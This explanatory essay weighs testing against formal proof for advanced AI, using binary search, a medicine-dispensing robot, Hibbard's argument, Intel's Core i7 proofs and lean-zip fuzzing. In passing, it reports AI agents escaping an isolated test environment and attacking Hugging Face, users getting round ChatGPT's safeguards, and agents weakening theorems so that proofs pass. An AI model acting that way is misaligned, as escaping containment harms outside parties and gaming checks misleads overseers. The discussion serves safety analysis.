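# Testing advanced AI when its safety cannot be proved, or when a proof is claimed

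## What is the claim that advanced AI must be tested even if it has been proved safe?

Engineers have two main ways to check whether a computer system does what it should. They can test it by running it and observing the results, or they can prove mathematically that its design is correct. Most software is only tested, but makers of processors, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries sometimes do both.

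The relationship between testing and proof became an ethical question once people began to plan for advanced AI, meaning AI at or above the human level across many tasks, or close enough to it that a failure could do very large harm. Some researchers wanted to rely mainly on proof. In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenged scientists to build systems with human-friendly values "that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement", in which a system repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubted that anyone could supply such a proof. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book whose first version dates from 2014, Hibbard (2015) argued that the risks of "above-human-level AI" make testing an ethical requirement, with or without a proof.

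### One small program

Binary search, a short program that finds an item in a sorted list, can introduce the terms. It works much like looking up a name in a paper telephone directory by opening it in the middle, seeing which half the name must be in, and repeating this with that half. Searching a billion entries takes at most thirty looks.

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. A specification for binary search might require that, given any sorted list and any item, the program return a position where the item appears or report that the list does not contain it. Testing a system means running it, or a copy of it, on chosen or sampled inputs and observing what it does. For example, a programmer might test a binary search program by searching the list 3, 8, 12, 20 for 12, and the program passes if it returns the third position. AI developers call their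 tests evaluations, or red-teaming when the testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

A formal proof is a derivation, normally checked by a computer, that a mathematical model of a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. For example, a short argument shows that binary search works on a sorted list. The program keeps two markers, low and high, which start at the two ends of the list. If the item is in the list, it always lies between the markers. This is true at the start because the markers enclose the whole list. Each step keeps it true because the list is sorted. If the middle entry is too small, so is everything before it, and the program can move low past the middle without losing the item. The same reasoning applies to high when the middle entry is too large. Each step either finds the item or narrows the gap, so the search must end, and if the gap closes with nothing found,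 the item was never in the list.

Deployment means putting a system to use where it can affect people outside the test, which for an AI company includes use by its own staff. Sun Microsystems deployed a faulty version of binary search in its Java development kit. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006), written by that version's programmer, describes the error. Jon Bentley had proved a binary search correct and then tested it in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, but it contained an error that went undetected for two decades. Bloch's version had the same error for about nine years. The program finds the middle position by adding the low and high positions and halving the sum, but a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,400,000,000, the sum wraps round to a negative number and the "middle" is −847,483,648, a position that no list has. The fault can occur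 only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote.

The proof had rested on an unwritten assumption that adding two whole numbers always gives the right answer. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had described this problem long before, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970). He proved a small division program correct, then asked what such a proof is worth on a real machine. He answered that programmers should state the properties on which the proof relies. His example required exact arithmetic on whole numbers from 0 up to twice the dividend. Binary search has nearly the same requirement, except that the arithmetic must be exact up to about twice the length of the list.

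Bentley's tests also missed the fault, which came to light only after deployment, when it broke a user's program, so the case does not clearly favour testing over proof. A single test on a large enough list would have exposed the fault, as would an attempted proof that modelled Java's integers accurately. Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not sufficient and "you have to test it too", but he also said that testing, code review and careful design are not enough on their own. Even his first repair for C and C++ had a flaw, which an engineer at Nokia pointed out.

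### What a proof covers and what a test covers

The two kinds of evidence differ in logical form. Let Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) mean that program *P*, after running on input *x* for *s* steps, has violated its specification. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the safety of *P* as

$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\,\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

or, in words: for every input and every length of run, there is no violation. ($\Pi_1$ is the logician's label for statements of this shape, a "for all" in front of something that a finite check can settle.) One test settles one instance. If the program fails, the general statement is false and the matter is closed. If the program passes, the general statement is still open, and it is still open after a million passes. A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM turned on this asymmetry. Readers could dispose of each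 faulty version by finding one input on which it misbehaved, but for the sixth version the question was whether they could find an argument that it was correct.

A proof covers all the inputs at once instead of checking them one by one. In the usual pattern, as Kang and Kim describe it, the proof identifies a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out a violation. The argument about low and high works this way. But the proof covers only the inputs that the model covers, on a machine that behaves as the model does, and a list of a billion entries on a real computer fell outside those limits.

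Dijkstra made the best-known statement of the weakness of testing when he wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" He drew this conclusion from a calculation about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which. Dijkstra concluded that testing a sample of cases from the outside could never be convincing, and that anyone who wants to demonstrate correctness has to look at how the mechanism is built.

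Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that trying every input proves a function correct if the set of inputs is finite. Kang and Kim agree that a check known to be complete amounts to a proof. But exhaustive testing is of little help for systems that read text, because there are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of just twenty lower-case letters, and a request to an AI system is usually far longer.

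A well-known warning concerns code that has been proved correct but never run. In March 1977, the American computer scientist Donald Knuth ended a memo by telling readers to beware of bugs in the code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it," according to CAUSEweb's *Quote* page on him.

### Hibbard's argument

Hibbard argues that AI above the human level is so risky that testing it is a moral requirement. There is some doubt that anyone can prove the ethical properties of such a system, and even if someone claims a proof, people should still test the system before they deploy it. Citing a study of Intel chips, Hibbard writes that engineers who prove a processor design correct should also test it, and that above-human-level AI will be many orders of magnitude more complex than a processor.

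Hibbard also makes two secondary demands. The first is that the effort to design ethical AI should include designing systems for testing it safely, and Hibbard sketches one, a simulated world. The second is that test results should be published. People who test a powerful system will realise that it could serve their private ends if they let it act in the real world, and Hibbard considers transparency the most robust defence against that conflict of interest. Publication would also allow the public to make informed decisions about AI policy.

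Hibbard did not set the argument out step by step. Written in full, it needs something like these premises:

1. A failure of above-human-level AI could be catastrophic.
2. It is doubtful that anyone can prove the ethical properties of such a system.
3. A purported proof leaves some chance of failure.
4. Tests can reveal part of what remains.
5. It is wrong to expose others to a risk that one could have reduced at acceptable cost.

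Therefore, whoever means to deploy such a system must test it first, proof or no proof.

The premise about catastrophe is Hibbard's own. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to play chess well, and which dismantles human infrastructure and human bodies to get material for more circuits. He also thinks that people can correct bad political decisions but probably cannot correct a bad decision in the development of AI. The argument depends on this last point, because if a failure is recoverable, people can deploy first and repair afterwards, as happened with binary search.

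He also doubted that AI could be proved safe. In the section on testing he expressed only "some doubt", but at the start of the same chapter he suggested that such proofs may never be possible. His main reason was that any system in the physical world knows its surroundings only approximately, so anything it proves about its effects on people is a statement of probability. His own design for ethical AI combines eight mechanisms. He expected so complex a proposal to contain errors, and he rated the prospects of proving its ethical properties "very low". A decade later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still found that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable systems. The argument for testing a system that has been proved safe does not depend on this doubt. It rests on the chance of failure that the proof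 may leave, so a reader who expects proofs of AI safety soon can still accept it.

Hibbard's claim that a proof leaves some chance of failure relies on a post by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives two reasons: the specification may not capture everything people care about, and the proof itself may contain a mistake. Both have happened in cryptography. One "provably secure" scheme for digital signatures, published in 2007, was broken two years later because of an unnoticed error in a four-page proof. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues more generally that because mathematical proofs sometimes turn out wrong, there is a limit to the confidence that any proof can justify. The Singapore document describes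 formal verification as a 100% guarantee, but only "given specified assumptions", so the remaining chance of failure is the chance that an assumption is false. Hibbard doesn't estimate the chance of failure. His argument requires only that it not be negligible relative to the harm, and if the harm is the loss of humanity's future, even a very small chance is enough.

Hibbard only half argues that tests can reveal some of the errors that remain after a proof. He says that experience with computer systems dictates the need for testing, draws a comparison with chips, and infers that the need "can only increase" because AI is more complex. That seems right, but complexity also shrinks the share of cases that tests can reach, as Dijkstra's multiplier shows even for a single component. A test also adds to a proof only if it does not inherit the proof's mistakes. Running binary search on a real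 machine tests real arithmetic, whatever the proof assumed. But checking a system's behaviour against a wrong specification won't reveal that error, however long the testing goes on, unless someone looks at the outcome and objects. Hibbard's plan does have people look at outcomes, which is a strength.

Hibbard writes that ethics require testing, but he states no general principle about imposing risks on other people, so the reader has to supply the moral premise. The closest he comes is a passage on politics that describes the designers and managers of advanced AI as agents of all humanity. Someone who acts for others and skips a safety check they could reasonably have made has arguably failed them, but Hibbard uses the idea to defend transparency, not testing. The premise also needs the words "at acceptable cost", because without them it would demand endless testing, or testing so dangerous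 that it did more harm than the fault it was meant to find. The demand for safe testing is effectively part of this condition. If nobody can test the system safely, the cost may no longer be acceptable, and the argument would then fail to show that the system must be tested.

### Necessary, sufficient, or better than proof

Hibbard concludes that testing is necessary and says that tests "augment" formal proofs. He does not claim that testing is sufficient or that it is better than proof.

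There is strong evidence that testing alone is not sufficient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had tested and validated that environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. This is a problem for relying on tests alone, because the force of Hibbard's argument comes from the risk of rare catastrophe.

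Several research programmes rank proof above testing. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for making AI safe. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), a programme paper of the British research-funding agency ARIA, predicts that traditional testing will be too unreliable to certify powerful AI, and in August 2026 the agency affirmed that the beliefs set out in the paper still hold. None of this contradicts Hibbard, because a person can reject approaches "based only on experimental tests", as Dalrymple and colleagues do, and still refuse to deploy a proved system that nobody has run. Advocates of proof also do not always promise that it will cover everything. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving, for instance, that an agent can operate only within approved systems, but grants that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks.

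Researchers in machine ethics had already treated proof and testing as complementary. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes testing as less exhaustive than proof but able to cover many more scenarios, and as probably crucial where a system acts through physical devices. Both can be true because a proof covers every case within its model, while tests cover a small sample of cases from the world, which is much larger than any model.

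MIRI and Hibbard disagree about the reverse case, a system that has passed its tests but has no proof of safety. MIRI calls proofs a useful complement to testing, which is close to Hibbard's view, but it also says of AI with human-friendly goals: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Hibbard thinks certainty is unattainable for any system in the physical world. He would have designers estimate the remaining errors, reduce them, and let the system act once they have sufficient confidence in it.

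## What does a proof about a computer system establish, and what does it leave open?

A proof checker can confirm every step of a proof about a computer system, but not the proof's assumptions about the machine and its inputs, or whether a system that meets the specification would be safe. In the binary search example, the false assumption was about arithmetic. An imaginary hospital robot can show the other ways a valid proof may fail to protect anyone.

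### A robot that dispenses medicine

Suppose a patient can safely take up to 4 g of a certain drug a day, and a robot dispenses it. The robot's maker specifies that the doses given to each patient on each calendar day must total no more than 4 g, and proves that the robot's program meets this specification. One night a patient asks for the drug at 23:50 and gets 4 g. The patient asks again at 00:10, and because the total for the new day is zero, the robot gives another 4 g. The proof is still correct, since neither day's total exceeds 4 g, but the patient has received 8 g in twenty minutes.

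The error is in the specification. Write $d_i$ for the size of dose $i$ and $t_i$ for the time at which the robot gives it. The maker proved that, for every date $D$,

$$\sum_{i:\,\mathrm{date}(t_i)=D} d_i \le 4\text{ g}$$

but the hospital's pharmacists wanted a limit on every period of 24 hours, so that, for every time $t$,

$$\sum_{i:\,t-24\text{ h}\,<\,t_i\,\le\,t} d_i \le 4\text{ g}$$

A single test run can expose this fault, but only if the input triggers it and the judge can see that the result is wrong. If a tester sends requests at 23:50 and 00:10 and shows the record to a pharmacist, the pharmacist will see 8 g in twenty minutes and object. Another tester might send a million requests at random times and check the results with a script that adds up each patient's doses by date and raises an alarm if a total exceeds 4 g. The record will contain many overdoses around midnight, but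 the script will pass them all because the tester read "a day" in the same way as the maker. A tester who knows the right rule but works only in office hours will also miss the fault, since no request comes near midnight.

Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, was gloomier in a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979). He wrote that neither tests nor proofs can detect an error in a specification, because the program does meet the specification, and that users then find the error very quickly. He was right about tests that people mark against the specification, like the script. But a tester who consults the pharmacist is in effect consulting a user before deployment, which matters on a hospital ward because a patient might otherwise be the one who finds the error.

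A limit on the dose in any 24-hour period would prevent this overdose, but the specification would still be incomplete. A robot could meet it by handing out 4 g of the wrong drug, or by never handing out anything. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, gives the extreme case of a specification that is logically always true, so that a one-step proof shows that any program meets it. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) gives a less obvious case, in which a program must split a number *C* into two factors. The specification requires only that *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds a rule against the number 1, and the next version may return −1 and −14.

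Even if the specification is complete, the proof may rely on assumptions that don't hold in practice. It may assume that each patient has exactly one record number. If two wards register the same patient separately, the patient has two numbers and gets two allowances. The proof may also model the machine's clock as one that never jumps. If the real clock jumps forward a day after a power cut, the program treats the last dose as a day old and gives another.

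A proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything it assumes without proving: the proof checker, the compiler that translates the program for the machine, the runtime software that supports it, the hardware, and the model of the machine. A compiler that mistranslates the comparison with 4 g could leave the robot with no limit at all, even if the program as written is correct. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and a defender of verification, listed most of these gaps himself and added, in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), that the manual may describe the machine incorrectly.

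On 5 October 1960, Smith recounts, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The officers who assessed the threat judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have helped, because the designers would have based both the specification and the program on the same model of the world, which left out the moon.

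Smith makes the same objection to simulations, which compare a program with somebody's model, not with the world. This is a problem for Hibbard's plan to test advanced AI in a simulated world. If the simulation's builders share the assumptions behind the proof, their tests will repeat its mistakes. People with different assumptions could build a simulation that reveals more, but it would still miss anything both groups had overlooked.

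### How much doubt is left

If the specification is right, the model and assumptions are true, and the trusted base has no fault, then the theorem rules out the harm that its makers had in mind. So this harm can happen only if at least one of those conditions fails, and the chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{harm the proof was meant to exclude}) \le{}& P(\text{specification wrong})\\ &+ P(\text{model or assumptions wrong})\\ &+ P(\text{trusted base faulty})\end{aligned}$$

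Here the model of the machine counts in the middle term, which leaves the checker, compiler, runtime and hardware for the last.

Suppose the robot's maker puts the chance of a wrong specification at 5%, of a wrong model or assumption at 3%, and of a faulty trusted base at 0.1%. These add up to a bound of 8.1%. Better proof checking lowers only the last term, so even a perfect checker, compiler and hardware would lower the bound only to 8%. Halving the chance of a wrong specification would lower it to 5.6%.

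These figures are invented, and their sum is an upper bound, since many specification errors never hurt anyone. The bound holds even if the failures are not independent, which matters because one misunderstanding about how a ward works could easily cause errors in both the specification and the model. But it covers only the harm that the proof addresses, so it excludes the risk that a robot gives a patient the wrong drug.

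The specification probably deserves the largest figure. W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist who defended verification in the letters to Communications of the ACM, reported that programs usually have more errors in their specifications than departures from them. He expected a verified program to go wrong by doing exactly what its specification required, for instance by sending out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified otherwise. The middle term is harder to judge. Smith complained that computer science had a theory of how programs relate to models, but none of how models relate to the world. He granted that trying to write a proof forces people to spell out their model, and that they often find mistakes in doing so. Writing a proof can therefore lower the first two terms as well, though the people writing it find these mistakes, not the checker.

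### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether a proof can justify any confidence in a program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that even in mathematics a proof convinces nobody by itself. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, put it in their own words, generalise it, and use the result elsewhere without meeting a contradiction. Until then, the proof may well be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, American and Japanese topologists published contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof.

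De Millo and colleagues believed that nobody would ever read proofs about programs, because such proofs are long and extremely dull. They pictured a programmer with a 300-line program and a 20,000-line verification. If nobody read the verification, people could only accept it on faith.

The defenders of verification gave different answers. Dijkstra wrote *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* in reply to the 1977 conference version of DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's paper. He said that everyone knew of cases in which a proof had dramatically increased confidence in a program. He agreed that mathematicians need to communicate, and even that long formal proofs are unconvincing, but he denied that proofs about programs have to be long. He said that people who chose their arguments with taste could keep them short, and that specialists were already exchanging such proofs. Leslie Lamport, a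 computer scientist at SRI International, considered a program a conjecture if it came without a demonstration of its correctness. He compared programmers who rely on tests to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on some diagrams.

Maurer and McCarthy expected the proofs to be long and dull, but this didn't worry them. Maurer pointed out that people trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and he hoped people would come to trust verifiers in the same way. According to McCarthy, researchers had known from the beginning that the proofs would be too tedious to check by hand, which is why they wanted computers to check them.

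Maurer and McCarthy turned out to be right about this. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no verifier would ever return the message "VERIFIED" for a complex real-life program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that the operating-system kernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, now has a machine-checked proof that it does what its specification requires for every input. A proof checker can do the work of human referees, who might get bored with such a proof, so the lack of human readers is not a strong objection to the proof itself.

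Some of their other objections have held up better. One is that people's wishes are informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other without a proof. Dijkstra mocked the 1977 wording of this, but Maurer accepted the point. He held that people can prove a program correct but not its specification, because there is no way to prove what users want. Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, observed that a specification exact enough for a computer is a second program, in which its writers can make the same kinds of mistakes as in any other.

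De Millo and colleagues also argued that a match between program and specification is worth something only if people derive the two independently. In real projects they seldom stay independent, because when a check fails, somebody changes one to match the other. The dispensing robot's fatal specification could have arisen this way. Suppose the maker first tries to prove that the program enforces the 24-hour limit, and the attempt fails because the program resets its totals at midnight. An engineer decides that "4 g a day" must have meant a calendar day and rewrites the specification. The proof now succeeds, and the project has lost its only warning. Smith thought that computer scientists should call such results proofs of "relative consistency" rather than proofs of correctness.

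Their last worry was that designers who take a proof to mean that a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, the failure is massive. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language for verified software, whose designers made no special provision for handling errors during a run because verified programs should not have any. One example does not establish a general law, but the danger is plausible. The bound does not capture it, because it limits how likely a harm is, not how bad it would be. If a maker removed the robot's emergency stop because of the theorem, the 8.1% would stay the same but the consequences would be worse.

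In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport wrote that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions from them. He also admitted that there were a number of naive believers in verification like those they attacked.

### Can deduction reach a physical machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer thought De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) separates algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract structure whose properties people can establish by deduction, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical cause, whose effects people can learn only from experience. Fetzer therefore concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

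Ten verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, in Communications of the ACM, that Fetzer's article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and that nobody in the field had promised absolute certainty about the behaviour of hardware. In the same pages, Fetzer restated the argument as a dilemma. "Absolute" verification is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, while "relative" verification applies to them but is not conclusive. Fetzer denied having called verification useless, but objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

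Fetzer attributed that belief to Dijkstra and the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. In 1969 Hoare had written that people could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by pure deduction. The logician Jon Barwise quoted the sentence in a 1989 article on the dispute, and the mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that Barwise had dropped the words "in any given environment". With those words restored, Hoare's claim is conditional, although Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the real surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

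Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets engineers abandon testing altogether. This is fair, but some people did hold that view. In 1989, McCarthy still gave the goal of program verification as "to eliminate testing the program on cases".

The best defence of verification was that it is applied mathematics. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge using equations that describe an idealised bridge, and the results are still useful. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* argues that a theorem about a program is a theorem about a mathematical model. The theorem applies to the real computer to the extent that the model fits, and people can seldom prove the fit, so they have to rely on evidence. Barwise called mistaking the model for the thing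 itself the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought that some verification researchers had come close to committing it. But people build computers and understand them well, so models of computers are better than most, and a correct proof is a fairly reliable sign that the real machine will do what the theorem describes.

This reply refutes Fetzer's pessimism but not his logic. Deduction alone can never show that the model fits or that the hardware works, so it can never reduce the last two terms of the bound to zero, but those terms may still be small. In a later forum post, Fetzer claimed that he had consistently accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and by then the two sides hardly disagreed about what a proof can do.

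The terms are likely to be large when the specification concerns the world outside the computer. McCarthy imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. This concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, so mathematicians can settle whether the program meets it from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. Another might require that the aircraft land safely. That depends on working sensors and radios, pilots who obey, and every aircraft in the area using the system. McCarthy compared the difference to that between commanding someone to do something and getting them to do it. He thought people could still prove that a program meets the second kind of specification, but only within a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave.

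Barwise thought that such theories were the weak point. A good model of a system's users may have to include what they believe about the system, what they want from it and what they can physically do. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" by comparison. Specifications for advanced AI will often be about effects on people, and specifications that concern ethics are even harder to write.

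The people who maintain seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, still test it. According to Paulson, they test code that the proof assumes to be correct, kernel configurations that the proof does not cover, and the kernel's speed. They also test the verified code to check that it provides the functions they intended.

### When AI writes the proof

For most of its history, formal verification took so much work that only experts attempted it, but AI has made it much easier. The software researcher Alperen Keles reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs, for a single project. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software in the world by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. These figures are impressions rather than measurements,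 but the argument depends only on the direction of change.

Keles points out that a checked proof needs no outside review, but the definitions, the models and the proof checker still do. In the past, outsiders could assume that the theorem behind a verified compiler or kernel was not trivial, because the work was held to a high standard, the researchers' reputations depended on it, and reviewers and other engineers examined the result. They can no longer assume this about a proof that an AI system produced from a short request. The social process that De Millo and colleagues wanted for proofs is now necessary for specifications, but there are far more specifications than careful readers. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to say which properties of which system were proved, and on what assumptions.

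Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus make much the same case. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expert help with models and specifications, so they have a commercial reason to say that such help is scarce. But most of their evidence comes from other people's studies. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a procedure by which several computers agree on a shared record. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In that study's benchmark, specifications written by leading AI models scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

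In another of their examples, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false algebraic statement to translate into Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system translated the statement but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, because 5 lies between 3<sup>1</sup> = 3 and 3<sup>2</sup> = 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible premise, so although the original statement is false, its translation is a theorem, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof of the translation.

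In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's checks, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. People cannot simply hand the reading to a second AI system either. When researchers used language models to judge AI-written program specifications, the models missed a quarter of the failures. All these figures will soon be out of date. A more lasting problem is that rewarding an AI agent for finished proofs also rewards it for weakening the theorem until a proof goes through. If one agent writes the robot's program, its specification and its proof, the same misreading of "a day" can appear in all three.

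Proofs that take little effort can still be useful. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model formalise some of the company's code, which led to 16 sets of changes fixing real faults. They think problems arise when people treat the same exercise as evidence that the code is correct.

Their preferred remedy is to derive the model from the code by a fixed, mechanical translation that experts have checked, so that correcting one faulty translation rule corrects every model that used it. An alternative that takes less work is to run the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which reveals some of the places where the model differs from the code. This test would not reveal the midnight overdose, because the program and the model would both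 dispense the second 4 g.

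## What has testing found in systems that had been proved correct?

Hibbard writes that engineers should test even a processor design they have proved correct, and cites as evidence an Intel study, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009). But the study reports nearly the reverse. Intel dropped its main kind of testing for one large part of the Core i7 processor and relied on proof.

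### Intel's execution cluster

That part, the execution cluster, does the processor's calculations. It implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks down a program's instructions. Intel's engineers normally check such a design before manufacture by simulating it. They list every interesting situation they can think of and feed the simulation random inputs weighted towards those situations, hoping to also hit some that nobody listed. Kaivola and colleagues call this method, coverage-driven testing, very powerful, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> of them. The simulated chip ran at two or three cycles a second and the real one at 2.66 billion, so all the simulation that a large server farm did before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of a real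 processor's running time.

For the proofs, the engineers used symbolic simulation. Instead of feeding the circuit particular ones and zeros, they fed it variables, and the simulator worked out each output as a formula, so that one run could cover many inputs at once. For each microinstruction, they proved a statement of the form

$$D \wedge D_E \wedge D_I \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{wb} = \mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{op}, \mathrm{src})$$

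On the right, wb is the result the circuit writes back, and spec(op, src) is the result the specification requires for the microinstruction op and the source data src. The left side contains the assumptions: some basic conditions *D*, conditions *D<sub>E</sub>* on what the rest of the chip sends to the cluster, and conditions *D<sub>I</sub>* on the cluster's internal state. The engineers derived the internal conditions in a separate proof, which still relied on assumptions about the cluster's inputs.

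The project took about twenty person-years, and five faults got past it.

| Fault | Why the proofs missed it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster signalled an event wrongly when it passed on certain data representing negative infinity | The specification allowed either behaviour | The first chips |
| If two threads reported at the same moment whether they were running 64-bit code, the chip stored one answer for both | The engineers had not yet verified this logic | The first chips |
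| The cluster reported the wrong type of error for some memory operations | The cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong | The first chips |
| The cluster wrongly raised a flag about lost precision | The circuit and the specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and missed the same change | Full-chip simulation |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the result of the next comparison | The engineers had not yet verified this logic | Full-chip simulation |

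Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the faults to wrong specifications and two to unfinished verification. The engineers had not proved anything false in any of these cases. The three faults that reached the first chips were the fewest for any cluster of the processor. This comparison may slightly overstate the benefits of proof, because Intel had about ten years of experience proving arithmetic circuits and symbolic simulation suits execution units particularly well. Still, it is good evidence that proof can replace a large testing effort without reducing quality.

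Intel still tested the cluster extensively early in the design, did some stress testing, and used tests as a temporary back-up where proofs were late. It also kept simulating the full chip, which caught two of the five faults. The engineers turned the proofs' assumptions into automatic checks that ran during these simulations and flagged any assumption the simulated chip broke. Kaivola and colleagues found this "extremely useful" for weeding out assumptions that were wrong or too strict. After the first chips arrive, Intel usually works on them for another nine to twelve months before they are ready for mass production. Its engineers run the real chips partly because no model captures every electrical and physical effect.

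The study therefore supports Hibbard only in part. Intel proved a component correct and stopped most of its usual testing, with good results, so the study can't show that every proof needs a matching set of tests. But it does show the value of testing a system against something other than the specification used in the proof. Full-chip simulation compared the chip with a simulator of the processor's architecture, which helps explain how it could expose the error in the precision flag. The proof had missed that error because its specification contained the same mistake. Kaivola and colleagues think that mechanically comparing their specifications with the model used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three specification errors.

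Kaivola and colleagues also give a practical reason not to do both full testing and full proof. Diligent testing finds most of the bugs, so adding a small proof effort finds nothing new and adding a thorough one finds only a few more. Partial proofs don't save much testing either. Engineers still have to exercise the parts they have proved, because coverage-driven testing uses known situations to reach unknown ones. For a processor, Kaivola and colleagues treat the choice of method as a question of how much risk a project will tolerate. Their reasoning is a weaker objection to Hibbard, who is concerned with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Finding a few extra bugs may not justify a second full effort for a chip maker, but one of those bugs could matter a great deal in advanced AI.

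### Faults just outside the proof

More recent cases show more precisely where the remaining faults lie. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a new version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and watching for crashes. The programmer who wrote the post gave the job to Claude, but first removed the theorems and documentation in case Claude stopped early because the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

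It found two faults. The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store *n* bytes of data, the runtime allocates 24 + *n* bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine this sum wraps round if it reaches 2<sup>64</sup>, so when *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the runtime allocates only 23 bytes. It then reads the file into that space and can overwrite the memory beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header is enough to trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Like the binary search error, the fault is essentially a sum too large for the machine's integers, but it is in the trusted base.

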